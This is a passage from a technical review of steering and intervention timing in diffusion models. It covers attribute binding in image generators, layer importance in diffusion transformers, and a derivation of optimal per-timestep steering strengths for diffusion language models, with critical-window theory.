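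Fathi and colleagues then divided the error in the region of the named object by the error in the region of the other object at each timestep. With natural colours, this ratio dropped below 1 at about timestep 600 and fell further towards 800. They interpret a ratio below 1 as misbinding, and conclude that the noisy timesteps that improve attribute accuracy also worsen misbinding. With unnatural colours, the ratio rose above 1 at the same timesteps.

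The ratio is a doubtful measure of misbinding, though. It was below 1 even for the correct prompt, "an orange carrot and another object". That prompt names the carrot and its colour but gives almost no information about the aubergine, so errors should be larger on the aubergine even if the model binds orange to the carrot. A purple carrot is also hard to predict from a prompt about a carrot, which would raise the ratio for unnatural colours. The ratio may mostly reflect how well the prompt predicts each object's appearance. Plotting the rate of wrong-colour choices at each timestep would be a better test.

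The attention maps are more suggestive. With the prompt "a purple carrot", attention for the word "carrot" fell on the aubergine, so the colour affected attention more than the noun did. This happened with both natural and unnatural colours. Fathi and colleagues also give one example from a full run of denoising. The prompt "a square table and another object" made a round clock squarer and left the table almost unchanged, and the effect vanished when they removed "square". This is consistent with misbinding during generation, but a single example can't show how common the error is or when it begins.

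*Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to extract features from existing images and found that those from the least noisy timesteps were worse for colour and appearance. The benchmark was small, but the result gives some support to the idea that noisy timesteps matter for colour. It is also consistent with the prompt-switching experiments, in which colour was among the first things to settle.

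### Layers inside diffusion transformers

Choosing an intervention site means choosing a part of the network as well as a timestep, because every timestep runs the whole network. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 use a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it again. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 are multimodal diffusion transformers, which put text and image tokens in one sequence and let them attend to one another. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) therefore labels each component by its timestep, layer and attention head.

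Because attention runs in both directions, the text tokens also pick up information about the emerging picture. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when a Stable Diffusion 3 prompt named an occupation but no gender or race, the text vectors soon moved towards those of a prompt with the stereotypical attribute. Steering only the image tokens moved the text vectors back the other way. An edit to one kind of token can therefore spread to the other, and the original text vectors may be a poor guide to what the text tokens encode later.

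Some layers in these models matter much more than others. *Seg4Diff* (2025) disturbed the attention between image and text in single layers of Stable Diffusion 3. Disturbing some layers made the picture stop matching the prompt, while disturbing others changed little. *TexTailor* (2026) removed blocks one at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, using 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relationships. Removing middle blocks generally did less damage than removing others. Cutting off the prompt from late blocks also did relatively little harm, which suggests that earlier blocks establish the main content and late blocks refine the details. These results give no reason to assume that the middle-to-late band from language models applies to image generators.

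Chen, Zhang and colleagues used patching to locate important layers. They generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race. Then they copied the image tokens' output at one layer from the second run into the first, and measured how similar the result was to the second picture. In FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks, similarity peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, or normalised depths of roughly 0.04, 0.32, 0.46 and 0.96. In Stable Diffusion 3, similarity was highest at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22.

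They call these layers "semantic binding hubs", but the experiment is about how a person's gender or race enters a picture and doesn't test whether the model assigns an attribute to the right one of two people.

To reduce stereotypes, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained steering vectors for these layers and added them to the image tokens. The table shows Stable Diffusion 3's results on their fairness measure, which is 1 if all groups appear equally often and 0 if only one group appears.

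| Layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Chosen layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Editing the layers chosen by patching worked best, but editing random layers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. Random layers also preserved image quality slightly better for gender and for race, and clearly better for the two together, so a stronger edit to the random layers might have closed part of the gap. Choosing layers by patching evidently helps, but these results don't show that only a few layers can control the attribute.

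Chen, Zhang and colleagues patched and steered only at τ from 1.0 to 0.7. They based this window on earlier findings that the main content of a picture forms early, and don't report trying other windows. In the prompt-switching study, gender usually settled in the middle of denoising, but it settled earlier in rectified-flow models such as these two. A longer or later window might therefore work as well, or might favour different layers.

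Some direct evidence suggests that the active layers change during denoising. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced which earlier features contributed to a feature at layer 12 of FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only four steps. It produced 80 such maps, 20 for each step. Text contributed most at first and the image later, as expected when the image starts as pure noise. By step 3, most of the image's contributions came from layers 0, 1 and 4–7, while layers 2 and 3 were almost inactive at every step. The text's contributions shrank fastest in the shallow layers. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image's share rose from 8.5% to 63.9%, a smaller shift than in FLUX, so text remained important for longer.

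A layer sweep at one timestep can therefore pick a layer that matters less at another. Testing every combination would avoid this, but a model with 57 blocks and 50 timesteps has 2,850 combinations, and varying the strength or token position adds more. Some methods restrict both the layers and the timesteps at which they intervene. *Layer-wise Instance Binding for Regional and Occlusion Control in Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) controls separate objects only during the first phase of denoising. At layer 0 and the layers that respond most strongly to text, it lets each object's image tokens attend only to themselves and their own description. This prevents a dominant background from overwhelming a small object, and it keeps one object's description from influencing another's tokens while the image is still forming.

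## How to derive a schedule for intervening across timesteps

Even an exhaustive search over layers and timesteps wouldn't explain why the best combination works. A more principled method would measure how much steering achieves and how much damage it does at each timestep, then calculate the right strength for each one. *Steering Without Breaking* comes closest to this method, for diffusion language models.

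Most diffusion language models start from a text of only masked tokens. At each timestep, the model predicts the masked tokens and a sampler makes some of the predictions permanent, until no masks remain. Researchers often steer these models with the same strength at every timestep, as *DLM-Scope* (2026) did with the 7-billion-parameter model DREAM. If the attribute they want to change settles in the early timesteps, most of that steering damages the text without changing the attribute much.

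### When attributes settle

*Steering Without Breaking* tracked topic, sentiment and style in four models. The researchers generated 5,000 texts with each model and kept those that a classifier confidently judged to have the attribute, such as being about sports. They then followed the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with that attribute. Their measure of commitment is how much these features' activations grow. They divided each run into equal blocks of timesteps, eight in the main analysis, and calculated each block's share of the growth:

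f_b = (growth in block b) / (total growth over all blocks),

counting any decline as zero.

In MDLM, which takes 1,024 steps, topic reached half of its growth by step 22 (2% of the way through) and sentiment by step 232 (23%). At the deepest layer studied, the first of eight blocks contained 71% of the growth for topic in MDLM and 75% in SEDD. In LLaDA, the first block contained about 72% of the growth for sentiment but only 27–35% for topic and style. In DREAM, nothing grew until the last quarter of denoising. The researchers suggest this is because DREAM started as an ordinary left-to-right language model.

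By step 22, MDLM has revealed only a few of its words. Its topic features were at first more active at masked positions than at revealed ones, which suggests that they represent what the model will write. However, the averages cover only texts that turned out to be about sports, so a comparison with texts on other topics is needed to tell whether the early growth is specific to sports.

### The best allocation

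Let α_t be the steering strength at timestep t. For weak steering, the attribute shifts by about α_t s_t, where s_t is the gain per unit of strength. The penalty is the KL divergence between the model's steered and unsteered predictions, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero without steering and can't be negative, so for small α_t it grows with the square of the strength, as ½c_t α_t².

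Each timestep depends only on the text left by the one before, so the costs of the separate timesteps add up to the cost of the whole run. The problem is then to

minimise ½ Σ c_t α_t², subject to Σ α_t s_t ≥ E,

where E is the desired shift. At the best solution, a little more shift must cost the same at every timestep, since otherwise one could save by moving some steering from an expensive timestep to a cheap one. The extra cost per unit of shift is c_t α_t / s_t. Setting this equal to a constant λ gives

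α_t = λ s_t / c_t.

The strength should be proportional to the gain per unit of cost.

Suppose there are two timesteps with c = 1, gains of 2 and 1, and a target shift of 5. The rule gives strengths of 2 and 1, for a total penalty of ½(4 + 1) = 2.5. Equal strengths of 5/3 give a penalty of 2.78. Steering only at the timestep with the larger gain requires a strength of 2.5 and gives the highest penalty, 3.13, because the penalty grows with the square of the strength.

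For a fixed total cost, the best schedule shifts the attribute ρ times as far as a uniform one, where

ρ² = (Σ s_t²/c_t)(Σ c_t) / (Σ s_t)².

With equal costs and eight blocks, this simplifies to ρ² = 8 Σ f_b², where f_b is now each block's share of the total gain. If the first block has 71% and the other seven share the rest equally, each of the seven has about 4.1%, and

ρ² = 8 × (0.71² + 7 × 0.041²) ≈ 4.13,

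so ρ is about 2.03. The best schedule achieves twice the shift at the same cost, or the same shift at about a quarter of the cost. If all eight blocks have equal shares, ρ is 1 and scheduling gains nothing.

The 71% is the share of feature growth for topic at one layer of MDLM. With the block shares that the researchers report using for steering, 8 Σ f_b² was 2.58 for topic and 1.44 for sentiment, which would make ρ about 1.6 and 1.2, respectively.

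### Feature growth as a stand-in

These values of ρ substitute feature growth for steering gain. *Steering Without Breaking* does not measure s or c. Its adaptive schedule sets the strength in each block in proportion to the growth there, with full strength where growth is greatest. This schedule is best only if growth is proportional to s and c hardly varies, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't verified either condition.

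A concentrated schedule can lose much of its effect if its timing is wrong. In the example with 71% in one block, if steering works best in the first block but the features grow most in the second, a schedule based on growth would achieve only 13% of the largest shift possible with the same amount of steering. A uniform schedule would achieve 49%.

Researchers could estimate s by steering weakly in one block at a time and measuring how far the finished text shifts. They could estimate c by comparing the model's predictions with and without steering at the same timestep. *SteerCheck* (2026) measured a similar difference in ordinary language models, adjusting each vector's strength until the KL divergence on neutral prompts was about 0.1. *TRACESTEER* (2026) instead trains a gate that sets the strength from the timestep and the model's uncertainty.

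### Results against uniform steering

Each schedule's results use the strength, out of 20 tried, that gave the highest classifier confidence while staying within the limits on text quality. The table shows averages over topic, sentiment and style, which were steered separately. Lower perplexity is better. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5. The table omits LLaDA's perplexity because repetitive text made it misleadingly low.

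| Model | Schedule | Confidence | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Uniform | 89.5% | 86.3 | 2.06 |
| MDLM | Adaptive | 89.1% | 59.7 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | Uniform | 97.7% | 83.8 | 2.00 |
| SEDD | Adaptive | 89.1% | 48.9 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | Uniform | 95.0% | – | 2.56 |
| LLaDA | Adaptive | 84.8% | – | 2.97 |
| DREAM | Uniform | 99.5% | 35.8 | 2.05 |
| DREAM | Adaptive | 98.8% | 20.8 | 2.21 |

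In MDLM and DREAM, the adaptive schedule gave nearly the same control with much lower perplexity. In SEDD and LLaDA, it gave better text but weaker control, so the averages don't show which schedule is better. When the two schedules were matched on confidence, the adaptive one had better quality 82.2% of the time. In 71.5% of such comparisons, it also beat a simpler schedule that steers at full strength during the shortest stretch of blocks with at least 80% of the growth, and not at all outside it. Varying the strength therefore seems to help more than just avoiding the wrong timesteps.

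When the schedules were matched on quality instead, the adaptive schedule had higher confidence only 46.7% of the time. This comparison is the closest to the theory, which predicts a larger shift for the same KL divergence. But confidence was often near 100% under both schedules, which may have left too little room for a difference. Matching on perplexity and fluency is also not the same as matching on the KL divergence used in the derivation. The advantage in DREAM disappeared when the researchers steered several attributes at once, with an average fluency of 1.34 for the adaptive schedule and 1.69 for the uniform one.

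The theory also predicts that attributes with more concentrated growth gain more from an adaptive schedule. Within MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, the three attributes ranked in the predicted order. But this test compared the schedules at the same peak strength, where the adaptive one steers less in total. With 71% of the growth in one block, and the same penalty for steering in every block, the adaptive schedule would incur only 13% of the uniform schedule's penalty. More concentrated growth means less steering, so text quality should drop less even if the timing is wrong. In MDLM and SEDD, the order also matched only when quality was measured by perplexity, not by fluency.

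Another way to use timing is to change the sampler's schedule. In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) use "commitment" for the moment when the sampler makes a token permanent. They changed either the order of commitment, favouring tokens that contributed most to a target such as negative sentiment, or the number of tokens committed per step. Both methods let them get more of the target by accepting lower text quality. They kept the activation steering constant, so the best way to combine it with the sampler's schedule is still unknown.

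### Critical windows

A separate line of theory explains why an attribute might settle in a short part of the run. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) analyse an experiment that adds noise to a finished sample for a time t and then removes it. With a little noise, a picture of a brown cat comes back almost unchanged. With more, it may come back as a different cat, and with a great deal, as anything. The critical window for "cat" is the range of t over which the result goes from reliably being a cat to being one only by chance.

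Two clusters of points are enough to show the effect. Put their centres 100 units to the left and right of a midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. Adding noise pulls both centres towards the midpoint, dividing their distance from it by e (about 2.72) per unit of time, while the spread stays at 1. At time t the centres are m = 100e^(−t) from the midpoint. A noisy point at position y, measured to the right, will end up in the right-hand cluster with probability

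1 / (1 + e^(−2my)).

From this we can calculate how often a point returns to the cluster it came from. We can also calculate s directly, as the average rise in the probability of ending on the right per unit of push in that direction.

| Noise time t | Distance m | Returns to the same cluster | Effect of a small push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 7.4 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 3.6 | 2.7 | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| 4.6 | 1.0 | 78% | 0.22 |
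| 5.6 | 0.37 | 56% | 0.16 |
| 6.6 | 0.14 | 51% | 0.07 |

Generation runs from the bottom of the table to the top. At t = 6.6 the outcome is almost a coin toss, and by t = 3.6 it is nearly certain. The window is short because the distance between the clusters changes exponentially and so is close to the size of the noise only briefly. With centres 10,000 units from the midpoint, the same rows would run from t = 7.2 to t = 11.2, which shifts the window without widening it.

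A push works best in the window, but starting early wastes less of its effect than starting late. Compared with a push at t = 4.6, a push one unit earlier in generation, at t = 5.6, has about 70% of the effect, while a push one unit later, at t = 3.6, has only about 6%. A schedule based on feature growth would push slightly late in this example. The chance of returning to the same cluster rises by 22 percentage points both between t = 5.6 and 4.6 and between t = 4.6 and 3.6, but the average effect of a push is nearly twice as large in the first interval. Even so, if pushes are penalized equally at every timestep, this schedule would achieve about nine-tenths of the best possible shift.

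*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves a more general theorem that doesn't assume any particular shape for the clusters and also covers text. In one example, two possible texts differ at d positions, and each token is masked with probability t. Seeing any one of the d differing tokens identifies the text, so the text remains ambiguous with probability t^d, and the width of the window shrinks roughly as 1/d.

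This could explain why topic settles before sentiment in MDLM. If two texts differ at 34 positions, there is an even chance that at least one of those positions is visible once 2% of the tokens have appeared. If they differ at three positions, it takes about 21% of the tokens to reach the same chance. These figures are close to the 2% and 23% measured for topic and sentiment, but real texts don't come in fixed pairs, so the match is only suggestive.

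A run can contain several windows, one after another. Li and Chen prove that when clusters contain smaller clusters, the process settles the broad group before the finer ones, for example "cat" before "brown cat". This fits the finding that image generators stop responding to different prompt changes at different times.

The theory doesn't guarantee that every feature has a narrow window. Li, Karan and Chen truncated solutions to maths problems at different points and had ordinary language models regenerate the rest 100 times. They counted a window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. Windows appeared in 42.2% of solutions by a Llama model, 30.2% by a Phi model and 16.6% by a Qwen model. For the other solutions, concentrating the intervention on one short interval would help less.

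### Whether the rule carries over to layers

One could also apply this schedule to layers instead of timesteps, steering each layer in proportion to s/c. This would at least correct for the greater side effects of steering at some depths, but *Steering Without Breaking* doesn't test it. The researchers chose their layers using probes and steering sweeps, and kept SEDD's steering at layers 5–7 for comparison with MDLM even though later layers worked better.

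*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) varies the strength by layer and token, using a rule of thumb that allows more steering where the activation already lies along the concept's direction. *Steering Without Breaking* argues against using the activation's level this way, because a high level may mean the attribute has already settled.

The derivation fails for layers because their costs don't add up. Each timestep produces its own predictions, but all the layers in a single pass contribute to the same ones. Two edits that change the output in similar ways therefore cost more together than separately. For two layers that each have c = 1, the cost is

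½(α₁² + α₂² + 2rα₁α₂),

where r is the overlap between their effects on the output. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1, r is 0.8 and the target shift is 2. The simple rule gives strengths of 0.8 and 0.4, at a cost of 0.66. Steering only the first layer, with strength 1, costs 0.50. With no overlap, steering both layers would have been better.

Self-repair, in which later layers undo an edit, can also break the assumption that the gains add up. An edit at one layer may fade while the same edit across eight layers lasts. A sweep of single layers would then find almost no gain at any of the eight, and the rule would leave all of them out. Self-repair causes no problem if later layers always remove the same fraction of an edit, because s is measured at the output and already includes the loss. Masked diffusion has some protection against self-repair across timesteps, because a word stays in the text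 once the sampler has made it permanent.

A schedule for layers would therefore have to measure combinations of layers. Finding how much the harms of intervening at different layers overlap takes one measurement per pair, or 496 in a 32-layer model. Pairs would still miss cases where the model repairs the change unless the intervention covers a longer run of layers, so it would make more sense to treat each block of neighbouring layers as a single site and measure the benefit and harm of intervening on the whole block.
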